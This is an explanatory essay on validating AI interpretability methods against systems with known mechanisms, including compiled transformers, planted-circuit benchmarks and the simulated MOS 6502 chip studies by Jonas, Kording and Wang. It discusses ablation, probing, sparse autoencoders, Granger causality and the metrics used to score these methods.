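# Testing interpretability methods on old software and other systems whose mechanism is known

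## Why interpretability methods are tested on systems already understood

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. An explanation might be a heat map over a photograph, a claim that one component stores a certain fact, or a diagram of the parts that carry out a task. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the computation it learns, so they have no specification to check an explanation against. Some researchers therefore test their methods on systems they already understand, such as a 1970s video game processor or a small network built from a readable program, and check how often the methods get the right answer.

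Nobody can check an explanation of a trained model against a known mechanism, because ordinary training produces a mechanism that nobody chose in advance. The explanation can be "plausible, confident, and wrong", as Maier, Bayer and Krauss put it in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), and nothing inside the network marks it as wrong. Repeating the analysis may not help. For example, saliency maps are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly drove a decision, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites experiments in which such maps still looked sensible after the experimenters had randomised the network's weights. Maps like these stay stable when the analysis is repeated because they hardly depend on the network.

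In a 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test on BERT, an early transformer language model, with every weight randomised. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the randomised model still showed internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. This is an easy case, since a standard correction for running many tests at once should remove the correlations. Misleading effects are harder to spot when they are well above chance but no larger than a random network would give.

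Comparing against a random network can show that an interpretability method finds mechanisms where none exist, but not that it misidentifies a mechanism that does exist. To detect that second error, researchers need to test the method on a system whose mechanism they already know.

### What a transformer is made of

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The intermediate results are called activations. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient gives that direction by measuring how much the output would change if an earlier number changed slightly. Many interpretability methods also use the gradient.

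Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is just a list of numbers. Attention heads then move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer *L* as

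*h*(*L*) = *h*(0) + Σ [Attn(*k*) + MLP(*k*)], for *k* = 1 to *L*,

which is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This is why it makes sense to ask what one head contributes: its output is a separate term in the sum. But later layers read the sum, so taking a term out also changes what they compute.

### What the methods are supposed to deliver

Attribution scores each input or component by how much it contributed to an output, often using gradients. A high score indicates that a part mattered, but not how the network used it. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is sometimes a poor approximation to a component's real influence.

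A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

Interventions go further because researchers change the computation and observe the result. In an ablation, or lesion, they remove a component or overwrite its activity. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If patching a component from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that differs between the prompts. The experiment can't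 detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Ablation can make a component that normally contributes to the answer look unimportant, because other components sometimes compensate for its absence.

Circuit discovery applies this kind of reasoning across the whole network to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers usually check a circuit by its faithfulness, which they test by overwriting everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

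Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to a popular hypothesis, superposition, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. An SAE is meant to undo the overlap by learning a large dictionary of directions, *D*, and rewriting each activation vector *h* as approximately *Dz*, where *z* is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of *z*. Researchers then name each direction based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

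The names given to the directions found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be convincing without meaning much. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers of widely varying sizes with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as those from trained models, both on reconstruction and on automated ratings of how interpretable the directions were. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying networks as they train, cites this result as one reason to doubt SAEs as a way to understand a trained model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods, including probes and SAEs, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family passes all three. The grades are judgements rather than measurements,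 but they fit the experimental results.

### Three strengths of ground truth

Ground truth is an account of how a system works that researchers know independently of the method under test. The usual substitutes lack this independence. Maier and colleagues list several: overlap with a box someone drew around the object in a picture, surveys of whether people trust the explanation, and comparison with where human players look on the screen. These all measure agreement with people, who may solve the task differently from the network.

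A testbed is a system with ground truth that is used to score a method. It also has to be complicated enough that the method could fail. The mechanism of a short decision tree is fully known, but explaining it takes little more than restating the tree, so it makes a poor testbed.

Testbeds differ a lot in how much their builders know, and it helps to keep three levels apart.

- **Every part specified.** The builders know what each component is and what it does, so they can mark any claim about any component. A microprocessor qualifies. So does a compiled transformer, whose weights a program computes from readable source code, as in Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), *Tracr*. There can still be argument over whether the builders' description is the only correct one.
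- **The algorithm specified.** The builders choose the steps of the computation and the components that should carry them out, then let training find weights that comply. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers with planted circuits of this kind. It can show whether a method picked the right components. It has no answer key for how the weights inside a component do their job.
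- **Only the behaviour specified.** The builders choose what the model should do and leave the implementation entirely to training. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 language models to give yes-or-no answers according to hidden decision trees. They know which input fields should decide each answer, but do not claim that the models contain anything shaped like a tree. They also kept any model that scored above 95% in validation, so a model can depart from its rule in a few cases per hundred.

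Papers at all three levels use the phrase "ground truth", which makes their results look more comparable than they are. For example, correctly identifying the decisive input fields in one of the *Pando* models is a real test of a method, but it doesn't show whether the method can find a circuit.

### From a known system to a score

One model from Lindner and colleagues can illustrate how a validation experiment runs. Its program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled model has four layers, two of which do nothing. In the other two, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head then averages the marks.

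1. Researchers start with the known system. Here the true circuit is that MLP and that attention head.
2. They run the method just as they would on a trained model, without showing it the answer.
3. They turn the output into a predicted mechanism that the truth could contradict. A circuit-discovery method already gives a list of components. A heat map needs more work, because somebody has to decide how bright counts as "involved".
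4. They score the prediction. Including an idle layer is a false alarm, and leaving out the MLP is a miss.
5. They draw a conclusion about trained models, where steps 1 and 4 are impossible.

Step 3 often relies on an implicit, arbitrary threshold. To avoid choosing one, researchers have the method rank all the candidates, then score the ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true item ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends much more on the top of the list. Researchers can estimate it by calculating, at each true item, the share of items ranked so far that are true, then averaging those shares. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of true items among all candidates.

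AUROC and AUPRC can disagree badly when true items are rare, as they usually are in circuits. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 10 of which belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 40 wrong connections first, followed by the 10 right ones. Each right connection outranks 950 of the 990 wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.96. AUPRC is only about 0.12, because the first 40 connections on the list are all wrong.

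Step 5 is the weakest. The usual argument is that testbeds are easy, so failure on one is bad news for harder cases, and failing tells us more than passing. *InterpBench* states outright that methods that cannot recover its circuits will not give faithful results on the best language models. Zhong and colleagues reason the same way about their negative results, and Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar, not a full validation. This seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that the testbed is an easier version of the real thing and not merely a strange one. Compiled transformers give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, but according to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks do not. A method designed to untangle overlapping features might do badly on compiled transformers for reasons that have little to do with language models.

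### The radio and the computer

Biologists debated testing methods on understood systems before interpretability researchers did. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) recalled a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He then imagined colleagues applying their usual methods to a broken transistor radio. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that removing a long extendable object stops the music, and names the object the Most Important Component. A student at another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead. Eventually somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two matters.

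The resulting catalogue helps if a part has visibly burnt out, but it is little use if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because their appearance and connections have not changed. Lazebnik blamed the lack of a formal, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. He answered the objection that cells are too complex for engineering methods by arguing that an approach that struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, which is now a familiar argument for testbeds. His account was satirical and did not report an experiment; the actual radio remained broken, and its diagram had been lost.

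*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) applied the joke to neuroscience. One researcher fits a cap of electrodes to a motherboard. Others film the heat it gives off and discover a "network" linking processor, memory and disk. A physiologist inserts an electrode into the part of the processor that does arithmetic, sees a response to certain numbers, and declares it a number representation area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that a working display requires the video card.

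Most of these findings are true, and some are useful. The heat pictures, for example, can diagnose a broken disk controller. But none of the findings explains how a computer computes. Because a method can produce only correct statements and still miss the mechanism, an experiment has to define what sort of answer would count before scoring a method. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the thought experiment on a simulated chip, and later testbeds more closely resembled the networks that people want to explain.

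| Testbed | What its builders know | How close it is to a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated 6502 processor (Jonas and Kording) | Every transistor and wire, and the logic they form | Not a neural network |
| Differentiable Atari console (Maier and colleagues) | Every instruction, memory byte and pixel | Not a neural network, but gradient methods can run on it |
| Compiled transformer (Lindner and colleagues) | Every weight, and the program behind it | Transformer architecture, but no training |
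| Planted circuit (*InterpBench*) | The algorithm and the components that carry it | Weights come from training; very small, one task per model |
| Planted behaviour (Zhong and colleagues) | The rule linking inputs to answers | A fine-tuned language model with about two billion weights |

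## Neuroscience methods applied to a simulated 6502 chip

Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They recorded the chip's activity, damaged parts of it and analyzed the data, then compared the results with what engineers know about how the chip works. None of the methods came from AI interpretability, but several closely resemble methods used there. Lesioning, or damaging a part to see what changes, is what interpretability researchers call ablation. A tuning curve, which plots how strongly a cell responds to different inputs, supports the same kind of claim as naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it most.

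### The chip and its three "behaviours"

The Visual6502 project had already recovered the chip's wiring. Its members stripped the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the circuits partly with software and partly by hand. They identified 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. Another 1,018 transistors, which only pull wires up to a default voltage, were not visible in the photographs, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

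A simulator based on the chip's wiring diagram calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record all of this at once, at roughly 1.5 gigabytes per second. Most neural datasets at the time covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. They could also break any single part and start again with an undamaged chip.

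Three Atari games served as the behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A fourth, Asteroids, was dropped because it didn't reliably produce a picture. Each simulation covered ten seconds and more than 250 frames. The recordings show the games starting up without a player, because the simulator ran at only 1,000 clock cycles per second, about a thousandth of the real chip's speed, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the joystick.

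### What a correct account contains

Engineers explain the 6502 in layers. At the top layer, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into control signals, and carries it out by changing its own state or communicating with the outside world. One-byte registers store that state. For an addition instruction, the control signals switch on the arithmetic logic unit, which adds two numbers and stores the result.

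Each layer has its explanation in the layer below. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which in turn consists largely of one-bit adders. A one-bit adder takes two bits, *A* and *B*, and a bit *C* carried over from the previous column, and computes

sum = *A* ⊕ *B* ⊕ *C*, carry = 1 if at least two of *A*, *B* and *C* are 1,

where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ. A few logic gates do this, and each gate is a few transistors.

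Jonas and Kording considered other standards of understanding, including Lazebnik's test of whether you can repair a system. They settled on asking how small circuit elements combine into a machine that computes, which is the question computer architecture courses answer. They would count a neuroscience method as useful if it moved a researcher towards the layered account above.

The correct description of the chip doesn't mention Donkey Kong or any other particular program, because the chip can run any program. Much of the later argument about the paper stems from this mismatch between the programs' behaviour and the target, a description of the chip.

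### Sorting transistors by their wiring

Some neuroscientists hope that a complete wiring diagram of a brain will reveal how it works. The 6502 has a complete wiring diagram, and Jonas and Kording had already analysed part of it in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). Their algorithm searches for the most probable assignment of cells to hidden types, assuming that the chance of a connection between two cells depends on their types and the distance between them. They applied it to the area of the chip around three registers, using separate connection tables for the different pairings of terminals.

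The transistor types it produced were sensible. One contained the clocked transistors, which hold digital state. Two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another controlled whether the three registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires.

The 2014 paper presented this result as a success, since computer architects would recognise the types. The 2017 paper reprinted it and called it "superficially impressive". In 2014 the authors wanted to know whether the algorithm groups parts correctly, and in 2017 they asked whether the grouping explains the processor. The grouping doesn't explain the processor, because a list of inverters leaves out what they invert and why. The second paper also objects that the chip has only one physical type of transistor. This objection seems weaker, since engineers themselves sort transistors by their role in a circuit.

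### Destroying one transistor at a time

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced the input of one transistor at a time high, which left it permanently on. They then started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
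| One game fails | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them is presumably slightly off.)

The last row shows the best-known result, in which breaking a transistor stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and the 6502's designers did not reserve any of them for a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude from this result that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The paper does not trace why particular transistors mattered to only one game, but a likely reason is that the games use different instructions while starting up. A transistor that serves an instruction found only in Donkey Kong's opening code would appear to be specific to that game.

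The May 2016 preprint of Jonas and Kording's "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" says one might conclude that the transistors seemingly unique to Donkey Kong are "uniquely responsible" for the game. The published version changes this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to the truth but holds only relative to the other two games. Testing more games could shrink this set of transistors but not enlarge it.

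The other rows are easy to misread too. Having no measured effect does not make the 1,565 transistors in the first row unnecessary. The test stops at the first frame, so it counts a fault that ruins the game a minute later as no effect. Forcing a transistor on also changes nothing if it is already on whenever it matters. A more sensitive measure of behaviour, or a different kind of lesion, would probably have moved many transistors to another row.

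Jonas and Kording say that if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, lesions could have shown which parts that operation needs. They accept that removing something larger, such as the separate graphics chip, might show roughly how functions are divided among components, but they do not consider knowing where a function is located the same as understanding it. Jonas described the remaining gap as "incredibly vast" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016).

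Ablation studies of neural networks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose removing an attention head hurts performance on one task but not on two others. The head is necessary for the first task on the inputs tested, and less necessary for the two tasks researchers happened to choose for comparison. To conclude that the first task is the head's function, they would need to know what the head computes.

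### Recordings that resembled a brain's

The next few analyses involved only watching the chip. Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" each time a transistor switched from off to on, by analogy with a neuron's electrical pulse.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tested whether individual transistors were tuned to pixel brightness. For each transistor, it added up the spikes over the preceding 100 timesteps and plotted the total against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. It used Space Invaders, which had the most even spread of brightness values. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, and others had a more complicated curve.

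The five transistors shown in the paper were known not to be directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness, but a neuroscientist who found cells tuned this way in an animal might conclude that they help to represent it. The paper suggests that the tuning may reflect different stages of the game. Both the picture and the code the chip is running change from one stage to the next, so the transistors' activity correlates with the brightness. Researchers who probe a neural network can make the same mistake of treating a correlation as evidence of function.

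The second analysis tested whether transistors spike in a coordinated way. The researchers chose 64 transistors at random from those with close to average activity and recorded which of them spiked together during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but shuffling the data to destroy any coordination greatly changed the distribution of simultaneous spikes, which indicates that the transistors were not acting independently. Neuroscientists had also found weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the group in populations of neurons, and they often take this pattern as a clue to how neurons interact. The transistors produced much the same statistics even though they interact in a very simple way.

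For the third, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over areas of the chip to imitate the blurred signals that electrodes and brain scanners pick up. Different areas had different rhythms. Their power spectra, which show how much of a signal's strength lies at each frequency, roughly followed a power law, with strength proportional to frequency raised to a fixed negative power. Jonas and Kording had expected sharper peaks. Some researchers treat such a spectrum in brains as a sign of self-organised criticality, where a system moves by itself to the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads without limit. That explanation is hard to apply to a processor. The chip's rhythms were real but incidental, and revealed little about how information moved through it.

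*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, finds a positive result in the chip study. It points out that people often take brain recordings as evidence that brains work nothing like digital computers, and that this argument is weak if a digital computer produces similar recordings. This is correct, though the similarity is no evidence that brains *are* digital computers either, because a measurement that gives the same result for two such different machines can't be used to distinguish them. The chip serves as a control here, as a network with randomised weights does in other tests.

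### Causal arrows and shared signals

Two of the analyses got part of the answer right. The first was Granger causality, which measures whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. To test whether *X* influences *Y*, researchers fit two models:

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*(*k*) *Y*(*t* − *k*) + error

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*′(*k*) *Y*(*t* − *k*) + Σ *b*(*k*) *X*(*t* − *k*) + error

If the second model has clearly smaller errors, researchers draw an arrow from *X* to *Y*. Jonas and Kording used the conditional version, in which both models also include the other recorded signals, to avoid crediting *X* with an influence that comes from elsewhere. They applied it to the averaged activity of five areas, looking 20 steps back. Two areas belonged to the decoder, and the others covered the registers, the status bits (which record, for example, whether the last result was zero) and the accumulator (the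 register that holds the results of arithmetic).

| Inference | Comparison with the chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder influences the registers | Fits the layered account, in which decoded instructions control the registers |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (Donkey Kong) | Wrong, because they decode independently |
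| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, because it does |

Both errors depend on which game is running, although the wiring is the same in all three. The program is probably the cause of the false arrow. It sits in memory, outside the recorded areas, and drives both parts of the decoder at once, so conditioning on the other recorded areas can't remove its influence.

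The missing arrow is less clearly a mistake. The accumulator can change the registers, but Pitfall may have rarely used that path while it was starting up. If so, the method described the chip's activity in those moments reasonably well, but the paper judged it against the connections the chip could use. Even when every wire on a chip is known, researchers have to decide which known fact to check a claim against.

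The second partial success came from using all 3,510 transistors together. Non-negative matrix factorisation takes a table *X* of activity, with one dimension for transistors and the other for time, and looks for two smaller tables *W* and *H* that contain no negative numbers and minimise

‖*X* − *WH*‖².

In effect, it describes the whole chip as a mixture of a few shared signals and lists the transistors that take part in each. A sparse autoencoder does something similar with many more signals.

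Jonas and Kording set the factorisation to produce six signals and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the clock's second phase, which runs opposite to the first. A third tracked the line that switches the processor between reading memory and writing to it. They gave the factorisation no information about clocks or memory, so these are real discoveries.

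Jonas called the findings "so incredibly superficial" in an interview with *The Atlantic* when the preprint came out, and said that the equivalent data from a brain would cost millions of dollars. *On finding Donkey Kong transistors in a MOS 6502 microprocessor chip* (2019), a blog post, reproduces his remarks. His criticism seems a little harsh, since any full account of the chip includes its clock and its read-write line. The better reason for caution is that the researchers could name the signals only because they had 25 labelled ones to compare them with. They also set the number of signals to six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and displayed the matches that were easiest to interpret.

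The paper lists further limits of this analysis. The data covered only the start of three games, so they left out much of what the chip can do. The method can represent only sums of signals, but transistors combine their inputs nonlinearly. It also returns a flat list, while the correct account of the chip has layers.

### Whether damage to hardware can reveal software

The most common objection is that the experiment looked for the games in the wrong place. A game's rules are in the program on its cartridge. The chip only carries out instructions, whether they come from a game or a spreadsheet. Commenters on the forum MetaFilter made this point in June 2016, within weeks of the preprint. Two suggested damaging the program instead, by altering bits of the game's code and seeing what happens. One added that hackers had worked out how programs function in essentially this way since the 1970s.

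A December 2017 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns gave a fuller version and asked whether the microprocessor question is relevant. Computers can rely heavily on software because their hardware is extremely fast. Neurons are roughly a million times slower, so an engineer who had to use them would build as many functions as possible directly into the hardware. Brains should therefore show a closer match between parts and functions than chips do. The post argues that neurological cases support this, because damage to a specific region very often removes a specific ability, whereas the damaged 6502 mostly either crashed or kept running. On this view, a fair lesion study would have tested the chip's general abilities, such as adding, comparing and storing numbers, because its purpose is to run programs.

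The neurological comparison is weaker than it looks because the lesions differ so much in size. A stroke kills many neurons in one place, while Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time. As a commenter on the blog pointed out, removing single neurons might also do very little in many cases, and removing a whole functional block of the chip might produce a specific deficit. The suggestion to test general abilities is good, and it is close to Jonas and Kording's own remark that they could learn more from lesions if they could control exactly which code the processor was running.

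A hardware lesion can reveal a little about the software. If breaking a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, then Donkey Kong's opening code probably relies on something that the other two games do not use. With enough lesions, researchers might build up a profile of the operations that each game uses. They would still not know in what order or why the game uses them, so they could not explain its behavior.

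The critics are right about why the lesion results were misleading, but their remedy depends on knowledge that a neuroscientist doesn't have. They know that the game is on the cartridge because they know how a games console works. Another MetaFilter commenter replied that neuroscience has nothing like a model of a "program" that can be separated from the hardware. Jonas likewise argues, according to SelfAwarePatterns, that we can't be sure the brain has no large software layer. A Donkey Kong transistor looks convincing to a researcher who doesn't know whether such a layer exists.

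The objection applies differently to neural networks. A reader commenting on the SelfAwarePatterns post imagined a computer running a network that recognises cats. Removing a neuron would mean deleting a node from the software, whereas removing a transistor could disturb every node, because the same hardware calculates them all. The closest biological equivalent to removing a transistor would be deleting a gene from every neuron in the brain. Interpretability researchers delete nodes, so they already work at the level the critics recommend, and the failure of the chip lesions doesn't by itself show that ablation fails on neural networks.

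The problem with ablation studies on the chip may partly apply to language models. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so it is somewhat like a general-purpose machine that takes the prompt as its program. Components that many tasks share would then resemble the chip's adders, and an ablation study with only a few tasks could mistake one of them for a component specific to one task. How often this happens depends on how much trained models share components between tasks, which can't be learned by studying a 6502.

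### Design, redundancy and the charge of a straw man

Neuroscientists were divided even before the preprint appeared. Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop in 2015. He told Science News that some of the audience loved it, while others said he was pushing the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the paper stated something that most thoughtful people believed but had not said aloud.

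Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in the same article. He said that brains vary in their response to the same situation, while computers are designed to respond consistently. Brain circuits can also take over for one another after damage, and learning constantly rewires them. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to an exact specification. He saw no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

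Jonas and Kording concede most of these differences and say we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic, it has one kind of part, and researchers can do whatever they like to it. They see little reason to think any of the methods would be more meaningful on a brain.

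This argument answers the objections about noise and redundancy well, because both mostly make an experimenter's job harder. It is weaker against the objection about origins, because a method could exploit regularities that evolution or learning produces and human engineers do not. Such a method might do better on a brain than on a chip. The same issue applies to trained networks.

A MetaFilter commenter recalled an electronic circuit that would be a closer match because nobody designed it. Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions by repeated variation and selection, to configure a 10-by-10 array of logic components to tell a low tone from a high one. An engineer would have used a clock to time the waves. Thompson's array had no clock and far too few components by conventional standards, yet it worked, and he said he hadn't "the faintest idea" how. The circuit is a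 realistic subject for these methods, but it can't be used to test them because there is no known mechanism to check their results against. The 6502's mechanism is known because people designed it.

Tyler Benster, in NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* (2019), compared the chip lesions with real ones in larval zebrafish. Researchers had recorded almost every neuron in the fish's brain as it swam against an apparent current, then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity correlated with swimming. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but destroying an area that supposedly supports swimming made fish swim more often. Benster concludes that brain lesions tend to change behaviour subtly, while a chip either crashes or runs, so lesions may be more informative in brains. Part of this contrast comes from the measurement, though, because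 the chip test checked only whether the first frame appeared and so couldn't detect subtle changes.

Benster's more useful point is that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation. Someone who set the voltages on a single transistor and watched the output would soon learn what a transistor does. They could then test a few transistors together and discover logic gates, and go on to a small circuit such as an adder. An adder for two bytes and a carry bit has 17 input bits, so a computer could run all 131,072 possible inputs. Benster argues that these experiments, together with the wiring diagram, could produce the layered description that engineers want. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that one could find an adder by isolating part of the chip and controlling its inputs.

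It is hard to know where a module begins and ends before testing it, and Benster admits that nobody knows this for the brain, or even whether the brain has such modules. Trained transformers are divided into heads and layers, but the architect chose those divisions, and a learned computation need not match them.

The straw man charge applies to some of the paper's language. The discussion ends by saying that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking", but practising neuroscientists combine methods and design tasks to isolate one function. The summary limits the claim to methods "used naïvely". The experiments support that narrower claim, since each analysis ran more or less by itself, without a hypothesis about the chip and with little follow-up. Jonas seems to accept the narrower reading. He told Science News that the field needs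 more testable theories to guide its data collection, and the paper notes that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

### The missing mark scheme

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes a satisfactory answer before applying the methods, but does not say how to score a partial one. Its verdicts are judgements, such as "less true" for the wrong Granger arrows. Jonas and Kording also had a result in mind. Jonas's project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, gives the goal as highlighting deficiencies in the understanding that such analyses provide. The Donkey Kong transistor is a false finding by any standard, but the lack of a scoring rule and the intended result matter more for the partial successes. A researcher with different sympathies could have looked at the same register circuits, clock signals and correct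 arrows and written a more favourable paper.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) is a later attempt to supply a standard, and it cites the 6502 study as evidence that the field needs formal definitions. It treats reverse engineering as faithful summarisation, so a description must represent the computation both accurately and concisely. This explains why Jonas and Kording say the chip's wiring diagram leaves them nowhere near an understanding, even though it is accurate enough to run Space Invaders. The diagram leaves nothing out, so it isn't a summary. The list of transistor types is concise but not faithful, since nobody could run a game from it.

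The paper could have scored some of its analyses numerically, even without a general definition. For example, Granger causality could draw 20 possible arrows between the five areas in each game. The paper discusses a handful of them and does not list which of the 20 are real, so a reader can't calculate how often the method was right or tell whether another would have done better.

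## Recovering cause and effect between components

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, later made the list of true causal links that the original chip study lacked. They disturbed the simulated 6502's transistors one at a time and noted which others changed. They then scored how well several methods could identify the same cause-and-effect pairs from recordings of the undisturbed chip, a task statisticians call causal discovery.

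### Labelling transistor pairs by experiment

Wang and Kording divided a run of 40,960 half-clocks (half-cycles of the chip's clock) into 320 periods of 128 half-clocks each. At the midpoint of each period, they forced one transistor to a chosen value, let the chip run for one half-clock, and compared the states of all the other transistors with those in the undisturbed run. They repeated this for every distinct transistor. Many transistors switch in lockstep for a while, so Wang and Kording kept one from each set of duplicates, which usually left 400 to 600.

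They defined the "temporal causal effect" of transistor *i* on transistor *j* in period *m* as

TCE(*i*, *j*, *m*) = E[ |*x*(*j*, *m*) after do(*x*(*i*) = *p*) − *x*(*j*, *m*) undisturbed| ],

where *x*(*j*, *m*) is the sequence of states that *j* passes through during the half-clock, do(*x*(*i*) = *p*) means that the experimenters forced *i* to the value *p*, and E averages over the time steps. If the effect is above zero, *i* counts as a cause of *j*. This works because the chip is deterministic, so any difference must come from the intervention. In a neural network, a change to one component usually shifts many later ones slightly, and somebody would have to choose a threshold.

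The window is short because a disturbance eventually reaches transistors that *i* affects only through long chains, and it can even return to *i*.

Wang and Kording used these labels to train a transformer that takes the recordings of two transistors and estimates the probability that the first affects the second. They trained it on Donkey Kong, using pairs from the first 1,755 transistors, and tested it on pairs from the other 1,755, over periods not used in training. The training set had three non-causal pairs for every causal one, but the test sets kept the natural proportions, in which causal pairs are very rare.

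### Why rare causes are hard to find

In the first period, about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs were causal. Suppose a test detects 90% of causal pairs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It would flag 270 causal pairs and 1,785 non-causal ones, so only 13% of the flagged pairs would be causal. For half of them to be causal, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.8%.

The results on the chip show the same problem. The table gives averages over five test periods.

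| Method | AUROC, Donkey Kong | AUPRC, Donkey Kong | AUPRC, Pitfall | AUPRC, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| LiNGAM | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Learned estimator | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

(Mutual information measures how much one recording reveals about another. LiNGAM fits linear equations and uses the shape of the noise to infer which way causation runs.)

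The standard methods look respectable when measured by AUROC. In the first Donkey Kong period, correlation matched the learned estimator's AUROC of 0.98, but correlation's AUPRC was 0.18, compared with 0.55 for the estimator. The estimator also stayed ahead on Pitfall and Space Invaders, although it had not been trained on either game.

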